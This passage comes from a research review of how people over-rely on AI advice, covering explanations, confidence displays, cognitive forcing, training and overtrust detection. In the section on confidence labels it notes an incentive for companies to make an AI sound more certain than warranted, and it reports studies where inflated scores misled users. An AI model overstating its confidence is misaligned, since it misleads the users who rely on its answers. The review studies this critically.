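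Incentives and feedback also improved people's unaided performance so much that the chatbot no longer helped on average. People's accuracy was still about 36 points higher when the chatbot's advice was right than when it was wrong, down only slightly from about 38.

### Saying "I don't know"

Unlike Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people declined to answer. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated movie, and could decline to answer any of them.

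The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would answer incorrectly. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did, and after the first experiment they showed participants recorded wrong answers. They also tried three leading models, which often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest question. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong answers but do not measure how often AI systems give them.

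In the first four experiments (1a to 3), participants could ask for the AI's answer, and in the last it appeared automatically. When money was at stake, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows shares of all questions, including those where participants didn't ask for the AI's answer.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
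|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI also replaced correct answers that some of them would have given without it. In the third experiment without money at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 40 percent without AI to 87 percent with it.

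Participants in the second experiment also reported more confidence with AI. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Money made people with access to AI more accurate in all three experiments that offered AI. When they could choose whether to see the AI's answer, money made them ask for it less often, on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27 in the third experiment. It also made them decline somewhat more often in the third and fourth experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but did not find this.

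Financial incentives did not come close to eliminating the AI's effect. In the third experiment, which put money at stake, participants without AI lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, while those with AI lost about 36 cents.

Some of the missing "I don't know" answers may not have been careful judgments about what participants knew. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer, and a participant who wants to finish quickly can copy an AI's answer about as easily as leave a blank. Without money at stake, participants also faced no penalty for a wrong guess.

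### When following the AI is reasonable

Both research teams acknowledge that following an AI can be sensible. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95 percent of the questions a user asks at work, and she would get 60 percent right alone. A wrong answer takes her 20 minutes to fix, while checking an answer takes 3 minutes and catches every error. As with responding to an alarm, checking is worthwhile only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Here, checking would save her an average of 1 minute per answer but take 3, so it would not be worthwhile.

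The table shows her expected loss in minutes per question, first in this case and then with a less reliable chatbot or costlier mistakes.

| | Wrong 5% of the time, mistake costs 20 minutes | Wrong 50% of the time, mistake costs 20 minutes | Wrong 5% of the time, mistake costs 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow without checking | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Check every answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answer alone | 8 | 8 | 80 |

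In the first case, the user does best by following the chatbot without checking. Missing errors doesn't by itself show that she was careless, just as it doesn't for someone monitoring a machine.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped declining to answer, because the AI in their study was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe, and nothing in the procedure indicated to participants that this AI was usually wrong.

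Suppose a participant with money at stake thought the AI was right 80 percent of the time. She would expect to gain 6 cents by repeating its answer and nothing by saying "I don't know." Checking the answer elsewhere, for example by looking up the color of a cartoon turtle, would raise her expected gain to only 10 cents, and few people would do that for an extra 4 cents.

The objection therefore explains much of what both teams found. People who think that an AI is usually right should decline less often and follow its answers even when they are wrong. They should also take more care when more is at stake, as participants did when the researchers offered money.

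This explanation fits the third experiment by Shaw and Nave less well. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and the chatbot was wrong about half of the time. They still followed 57.7 percent of the wrong answers they saw in the chat. They had only seven questions to learn from, and the figure includes early questions, before they had seen much feedback. Even so, participants who had just seen the chatbot get an answer wrong had good reason to work out the next one themselves.

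The objection also doesn't show that participants' beliefs about AI were sound. A person might know from experience that chatbots are usually right but fail to consider that a system trained mostly on text might get a minor visual detail in a film wrong. Her trust could be well calibrated on average but have poor resolution. Biswas and colleagues found the related problem that people carried some of their trust in an AI from one task to another.

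No one has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, the change would often be an improvement, because most of the answers people give instead would be correct.

### Why confidence rises

A person who takes an answer from an adviser she believes is right 90 percent of the time should be about 90 percent confident in it. So the jump in confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 among the film participants is roughly what one would expect if they thought the AI was usually right. Part of the difference may also arise because participants without AI rated their confidence even after declining to answer. But they declined only 17 percent of the time, so this can explain only a few points.

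The same reasoning fits Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which average confidence was 65.3 percent without the chatbot and 77.0 percent with it. Someone who is 65 percent confident in her own answers and takes half her answers from an AI she believes is right 90 percent of the time should be about 78 percent confident on average.

It fits the third experiment less well. Confidence was no lower on questions where the chatbot was wrong, and there was no clear evidence that incentives and feedback changed it. Feedback should have made participants doubt answers they took from the chatbot, although it could also have made them surer of answers they worked out themselves. Participants were still more likely to be right when they were more confident.

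Working with a machine doesn't always make people more confident. In an experiment described by PsyPost, people felt less sure of their decisions when they believed their partner was a machine, although they performed just as well. The increase in confidence in the chatbot studies probably comes from receiving a fluent answer that people expect to be right.

These studies also don't establish whether participants were confident in their answers or in their own ability. Consulting a good adviser can justify being sure of an answer, but not believing that one is good at such questions. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which searching the internet led people to overestimate how well they could explain things themselves. Researchers could test for the same mistake with chatbots by asking people to predict how they would do on new questions without AI, then giving them those questions.

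## Showing users explanations and confidence

People who follow a chatbot's wrong answer often see no sign that it is wrong. Designers have tried to provide such signs by explaining each answer, estimating how likely it is to be right, or stating what the system does badly.

### The argument for telling users more

The case for these displays has four steps:

1. People rely on machines in the wrong cases because they lack information about them.
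2. An interface can supply this information.
3. People will use it case by case, following the machine where it is reliable and overruling it where it is not.
4. Their reliance will therefore become more appropriate, and their decisions will improve.

People often lack information, but giving it to them doesn't guarantee that they will use it. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver displayed a sign that it had lost its satellite position, and the officers overlooked it. The fourth step of the argument also depends on the unstated assumption that people can do better than the machine in the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

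### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

In AI decision support, an explanation usually shows why the system gave a particular answer. A program that classifies reviews as positive or negative might highlight the words that most influenced its answer. In theory, a user who sees irrelevant words highlighted will realize that the answer may be wrong.

In an early study, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students who were told why an aid might make errors trusted it more, even when it didn't deserve that trust. Such a general explanation can make errors less alarming, but it may not help people tell whether the aid has failed in a particular case.

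Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a similar problem with explanations of individual answers. In their studies, 1,626 people judged beer or book reviews, or answered law school admission test questions. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was usually a set of highlighted words for the reviews, and it was a short written argument for the test questions.

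Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so the net change was minimal. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, with or without explanations.

Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people detected fake reviews with 51.1 percent accuracy on their own and 74.6 percent with the AI, which scored 87.0 percent by itself.

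An experiment with a very accurate AI can make an explanation look informative even if it only persuades people to accept the AI's answers. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, to questions with two options. If the AI is right 87 percent of the time, people gain 8.7 correct decisions per 100 and lose 1.3, so their accuracy rises by 7.4 points. If the AI is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out.

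Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that included evidence against the AI's answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, some participants saw highlighted evidence for both possible answers. These participants seemed less prone to follow wrong advice than people who saw evidence only for the AI's answer, but their overall accuracy was no better. In the main study, an adaptive version showed evidence for the alternative only when the AI's confidence was low. This didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

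In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants who received AI advice were slightly more confident in their decisions than those who didn't. There was no evidence that adding explanations to the advice raised their confidence further.

### Explanations that help people check an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the user verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

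One of their examples is a maze. An AI reports that there is a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either solve the maze herself or take the AI's word for it. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it in seconds. She accepts the answer if the path is open and solves the maze herself if the line crosses a wall. (The help is one-sided, because a faulty path doesn't prove that no other path exists.)

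If answers are easy to verify, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80 percent of images correctly on her own and gets help from an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts its answer in 10 of 100 cases and gets 80 percent of the other 90 right herself, for a total of 82 correct answers.

Explanations that look similar can differ in how much they help. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm the answer. Highlighted words in a film review are not enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may praise the special effects at the start and condemn the film at the end. An AI that highlights the praise and calls the review positive gives a wrong answer for a plausible reason. An AI can also give a right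 answer for a bad reason, and the user may then reject the answer.

On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe the AI's actual reasoning. An accurate description helps engineers look for faults in a model, but a user making a single decision needs an explanation she can check.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies and judged whether the explanation in each let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's answers and confidence without explanations.

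Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were published. They counted written arguments as verifiable in some studies and not in others, and knowing that an explanation had helped could have influenced that judgment. It would be better for independent raters to judge the explanations before the experiment.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues provided more direct evidence by varying how hard the mazes were in their experiments. Highlighting a path reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard, which is when checking a path saves the most work.

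The word "only" in Fok and Weld's claim may be too strong, since Berger and colleagues' review suggested that explanations can also help people who know from past outcomes when the AI tends to fail.

Many important decisions also leave little to verify. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant can't check today whether the defendant will commit a crime next year, however good the explanation. Fok and Weld accept that this limits how much any explanation can help with such decisions.

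### Numerical confidence

A confidence score estimates the probability that a particular answer is right. An accurate score addresses the user's problem more directly than an explanation does.

In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested continually updated confidence information with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches with an automated aid that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so following a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

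Pilots with the updated display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were better at estimating the aid's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. This is good evidence for the design argument, since the information changed what pilots did and improved the result.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) had a more mixed result. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gained 5 cents for each correct prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Some of the 72 participants in the first experiment saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

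Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores trusted it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. They did so even when they had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. But their final decisions were no more accurate. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on how well people's trust matched the AI's reliability.

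Zhang and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated trust improves decisions only if people know things that make up for the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 percent of 60 high-confidence cases and 60 percent of 40 low-confidence cases, for a total of 78 correct answers. A user who understands the confidence scores perfectly follows the AI in the first group and decides the other 40 cases herself. The total rises to 84 if she gets 75 percent of those right, stays at 78 if she gets 60 percent right, and falls to 74 if she gets 50 percent right.

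The pilots were in a better position than the people predicting incomes. They were trained for the task, and they could see how the aircraft responded and adjust. Someone predicting a stranger's income from a table of facts has little to add when the AI is unsure.

### Why matching average accuracy is not enough

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with a score of 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time. But a calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to follow. The table shows three imaginary programs that each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right.

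| Program | Score shown | Number of answers | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| B | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| C | 99% | 60 | 54 |
| C | 80% | 40 | 16 |

Suppose a user is right 60 percent of the time on both the easier and the harder questions, and follows a program's answer whenever its score is above 60 percent. With program A or C, she follows every answer and gets 70 right. With program B, she follows the 60 high-scoring answers, of which 54 are right, and works out the other 40 herself, getting 24 right, for a total of 78.

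Programs A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Program C's scores are too high but separate the answers as well as B's do. A user who learned from experience that a score of 80 percent from C is a bad sign could also get 78. Experience would not help with program A, because its score never changes.

Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "discrimination" or "metacognitive sensitivity". It corresponds to resolution in a person's trust. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that measuring this ability in AI systems is likely to be critical to helping people use the systems' advice. They base this partly on research into how pairs of people combine judgments, and propose experiments to test it with AI.

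### Users rarely notice misleading scores

A program that overstates its confidence would be harmless if users noticed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether they do. In the first of two experiments, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Its confidence scores averaged 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

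| Average score | Participants who judged the scores correctly as too low or too high | Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 28.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | – | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26.2% | 7.2 points |

Most participants thought the misleading confidence scores were appropriate. Those who saw inflated scores followed more wrong advice, and those who saw low scores rejected more good advice. Both groups gained less from the AI than people who saw accurate scores. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem.

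In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 participants whether the scores were too high, too low or about right. Participants also learned whether each practice answer was correct and how well the AI had done overall. About three quarters of those with misleading scores now recognized the problem. Participants with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but rejected good advice more often, so they did not do significantly better overall. They also trusted the AI's answers less, although its accuracy was still 70 percent, possibly because they took the warning about the scores to apply to the answers too.

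If a developer knows that an AI's scores are 10 points too high, lowering them seems better than asking users to make the correction.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) examined confidence labels that were misleading in individual cases. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with answers from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each of the AI's answers had a high, medium or low confidence label.

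On eight puzzles, the label matched the answer ("high" for a right answer or "low" for a wrong one), and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On the seven puzzles where the label was backward, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a test of calibration, but it is closer to a test of discrimination, because they varied whether the label matched each answer. The difference also depends on how many answers in each group were right, since people gain mainly from right advice.

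Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, eight had a label that matched the advice, high when it was correct or low when it was wrong, which is barely better than chance. Participants still tended to follow high-confidence answers, including wrong ones. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful, at 2.48 on a four-point scale compared with 1.87 for low-confidence advice. A company that judges its AI by user ratings therefore has an incentive to make it sound more certain than it should.

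### Uncertainty in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually don't display a confidence score, so users infer confidence from the text. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. People who read the models' standard explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did.

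Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect each model's own confidence made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In this case the useful information already existed, but the standard text did not convey it. The method works only if the model's probabilities are informative and the developer can access them.

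The wording of a hedge also matters. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but," people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. They seemed to improve because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

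A first-person hedge may work better because it resembles what an unsure person would say. But a chatbot that began every answer with "I'm not sure" would, like program A, give the same signal for right and wrong answers, so users couldn't tell which ones to check.

A chatbot's answer can also contain several claims, some much less certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show users which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small language model released in 2024. Four of the answers were right. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

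One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or colored highlighting on individual words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
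| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Although highlighting uncertain words marked reasons for doubt, it made people agree with the model more, by about 6 points both when it was right and when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with explanations.

Showing people scores for each step made them check less. They clicked links on 31.8 percent of questions, compared with 55.7 percent for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. If so, people relied on the model's assessment of itself instead of an independent check. Their accuracy didn't drop noticeably, which may mean that the checks they skipped would have helped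 little. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the questions right.

These results don't rule out a benefit from detailed uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's scores unadjusted, and such scores often indicate too much confidence, even when the answer is wrong. They also balanced the questions by whether the model was right and by how uncertain it was. If high uncertainty was as common among right answers as among wrong ones, the displays contained no information that could have improved people's decisions.

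### Disclosing a system's limitations

Developers can also describe an AI's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each looked at 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI's estimate of how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the areas that influenced the estimate.

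Five groups of participants received different introductions to the system. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw confident examples, the third saw unconfident examples, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

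Learning about this weakness had small and inconsistent effects. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that learned about the weakness differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. A general trust questionnaire showed no reliable effect. Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

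Ventura and colleagues conclude that the images people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than others. The set explained about 31 percent of the variance in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3 percent.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. Performance varied from set to set, so the gap between trust and performance would have varied too, even if everyone had given the same trust rating. The trust ratings alone give a fairer comparison. The set people saw explained about 6 percent of the variance in those ratings, and the introduction explained about 5 percent.

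The experiment also measured ratings, not decisions, so it can't show whether the disclosure would have changed how people used the AI's advice. A warning that predictions can change when an image is blurred is useful mainly to someone who can recognize a blurred image and take another. A disclosure might be more useful if it named conditions that users can spot and act on.

### When each display helped

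No display improved reliance in every setting. The table lists the conditions in which each kind of display helped or, the evidence suggests, could help.

| Display | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Explanations | Checking the answer with the explanation took less work than solving the problem, as with a path through a hard maze. |
| Numerical confidence | The scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and users could do better than the machine when its score was low, as the pilots could. |
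| Verbal hedges | The wording followed the model's own confidence, or the hedge was in the first person. |
| Disclosed limitations | None established for decisions. Ventura and colleagues found inconsistent effects on ratings. |

For factual questions, these conditions favor giving users a link to a passage that settles the matter, which they can check, unlike a confidence score. But the link has to work. Some participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment complained that the model's links were broken or irrelevant, though a few took this as a sign that the answer might be wrong.

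## Getting users to check the machine's answers

A link to a good source helps only if people open it, and Villavicencio and colleagues' participants often didn't. Researchers have tried to get people to check more by making checking easier, changing when the machine's answer appears, and training or prompting users. All of these measures depend on users being able to recognize an error when they look.

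### Checking as a choice

People may leave answers unchecked because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022; published in a journal in 2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking, often without being conscious of it. Put simply, a person checks if

chance that the AI is wrong × gain from correcting it > effort of checking

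Designers can encourage checking by making it easier or raising the stakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested both approaches in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In four of the experiments, the researchers measured how often participants accepted its wrong suggestions.

| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
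|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, with no explanation | Rose |
| Highlighted the AI's path to the exit | Fell in hard mazes, with no clear change in easy or medium ones |
| Described the path in words ("left, up, right") | No clear difference from giving no explanation |
| Turned the highlighted path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero in hard mazes (15 participants) |
| Paid 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Fell |

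These results mostly fit the cost-benefit account. A highlighted path saves little work in a maze that people can solve at a glance, but a lot in a 50-by-50 grid. Following written directions through such a grid is itself hard work. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes, and it didn't clearly do so.

A larger bonus increased what participants could gain by checking. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, checking can earn a participant at most 0.2 cents per maze on average when a correct answer pays 1 cent, and 10 cents when it pays 50. Participants didn't know the exact error rate, but they had seen the AI make mistakes in practice.

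The mazes made checking unusually effective. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path carefully would find the error. A chatbot, by contrast, can give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no visible flaw. The blue path is also less useful than it looks, because a program that can detect that its path crosses a wall should reject the answer instead of showing it.

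### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely evaluate an AI's answers individually and instead form a general impression of its competence. If so, designers need to interrupt this habit. Cognitive forcing does this with interface features that make users think before they see or accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs have a similar purpose.

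In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. A simulated AI failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

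| Finding the main source of carbohydrates | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 percent. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, the share fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even with forcing, people did much worse than those without AI on the meals that the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which is best.

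Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that it lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent on the meals that the AI got right, which made up three quarters of the total. This loss offset most of the 19-point gain on the meals that the AI got wrong.

If those rates held for other systems, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time. The rates would probably change with a better AI, but a measure that makes people more skeptical of every answer helps less when few answers are wrong.

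### Who disliked forcing, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler AI designs (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less willing to use the system often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

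The claim depends mainly on correlations. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less and like the system less. This may be because they disliked having to think, or because they had noticed the AI's errors.

The researchers also compared people by their need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among high scorers, forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 77 to 57 percent. Among low scorers, the share fell from 50 to 37 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Only the high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simpler ones.

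Buçinca and colleagues warn, reasonably but on weak evidence, that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and those who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy in finding the source of carbohydrates by 21 points for people who scored high on this trait and 17 for those who scored low. The difference was clearer for the complete decision, where accuracy rose from 2 to 11 percent for high scorers and from 3 to 6 percent for low scorers. But the researchers analyzed the two groups separately, so their results don't establish that one benefited more than the other.

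### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking users for their own answer first is a simple form of cognitive forcing. It gives them an independent opinion to compare with the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made better decisions if they decided for themselves before seeing a recommendation.

People who answer before seeing the machine's answer may become attached to their own. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists examining X-rays, comparing those who saw an AI's answer from the start with those who first recorded a provisional answer. The second group were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

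Sticking to one's own answer can be as harmful as following the AI too readily. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants answered first and then rejected most of the helpful advice. People who stick to their own answers do worst when the machine is much more accurate than they are, so asking users to answer first makes more sense when the two are about equally accurate.

### Forcing with language models

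Chatbots already use one of the forcing designs, since people usually have to open a chat and ask for an answer. Shaw and Nave's participants had to do this, but they still followed most of the wrong answers they saw. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants did only slightly better when they had to ask for the AI's answer than when it appeared automatically. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but making people ask for an answer seems to offer little protection against wrong ones.

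Other forcing designs are harder to transfer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the approach to AI-generated plans for a writing task. A writing plan has no single correct version, so researchers can't count errors as they can in tasks involving mazes or meals.

The study's outcomes include trust, overreliance and people's own judgments of how critically they are thinking. Those judgments can be misleading. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students believed they learned more from passive teaching but actually learned more from active teaching. Users may likewise feel they have examined a plan carefully when they have missed its faults.

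### Training with real failures

In a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that participants who had seen an automated aid give false diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only been told it might fail.

In a companion experiment in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested training in which a diagnostic aid missed faults. They told 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of ten faults during training. In the main test, it worked correctly for nine faults before missing one.

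Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 percent overlooked the first fault the aid missed in the test, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure what the others had learned in training.

The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who followed it had left unchecked at least one reading they needed to verify the diagnosis. But a fifth had looked at every relevant reading and still accepted it, so getting people to look at the evidence is not always enough.

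This suggests that training should show users each important kind of failure. A radiologist who has seen an AI overlook tumors may watch for that error but still accept the AI's false descriptions of the tumors it finds. The experiment was small, and participants were tested on the same day they were trained, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

### Accountability

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their performance to someone else. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students using an automated aid. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not.

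The result was different for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in a flight simulation. However, pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Professional pilots may feel responsible whatever an experimenter tells them, which would leave little room for improvement. Careful pilots may also both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

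Whether users check a machine's answers also depends on what they are held accountable for. If a hospital reviews only the cases in which doctors overruled an AI, doctors have a reason to follow its advice. Also reviewing cases in which they accepted wrong advice gives them a reason to check it.

### Prompts when a user seems to trust too much

A constant reminder to check has little effect. In one experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the automated aid, and students made just as many errors. Telling them in training that they must verify every instruction didn't significantly help either. A reminder that always appears gives users no information about when checking matters.

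A system can instead prompt users only when they seem to trust it too much. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested this in 2020 with 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. Participants could inspect the road themselves or leave it to automatic inspection, which became less reliable in some weather.

The detector infers overtrust from three steps:

1. It estimates how likely the automation and the user each are to succeed in the current conditions.
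2. It assumes that a user chooses the automation only if she thinks it is more likely to succeed than she is.
3. If she chooses the automation when she is actually more likely to succeed, she must be overestimating it.

Suppose fog reduces the automation's chance of success to 40 percent, while the user's own chance is 70 percent. If she still chooses the automation, the detector infers that she thinks it will succeed more than 70 percent of the time. Okamura and Yamada found that a simple cue at such moments made people significantly better at adjusting their use of the automation.

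The second step is the weakest. A user may choose the automation because she is tired or busy, even if she knows she would be more accurate. Her behavior would look like overtrust, but she would learn nothing new from a message about the machine's reliability. The detector also needs good estimates of both success rates, which are easier to get in a simulation than in a conversation with a chatbot.

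*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that tries to detect overtrust during a conversation. It estimates the user's trust mainly from how often she accepts its answers, and less from her own ratings. A separate score estimates how trustworthy the system is, and the chatbot intervenes if the user's trust exceeds this score by more than a set amount.

The chatbot is still far from an automatic detector, because a human observer judges the events that change its trustworthiness score. The score also starts from a general benchmark, so it may be too high for a task that the model does badly. Ding and colleagues recorded 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. Their design responded to overtrust with explanations, but they found that all six corrections they observed narrowed the gap. Six is a very small sample, and the gap could narrow because the system's score rises,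 even if the user is no more careful.

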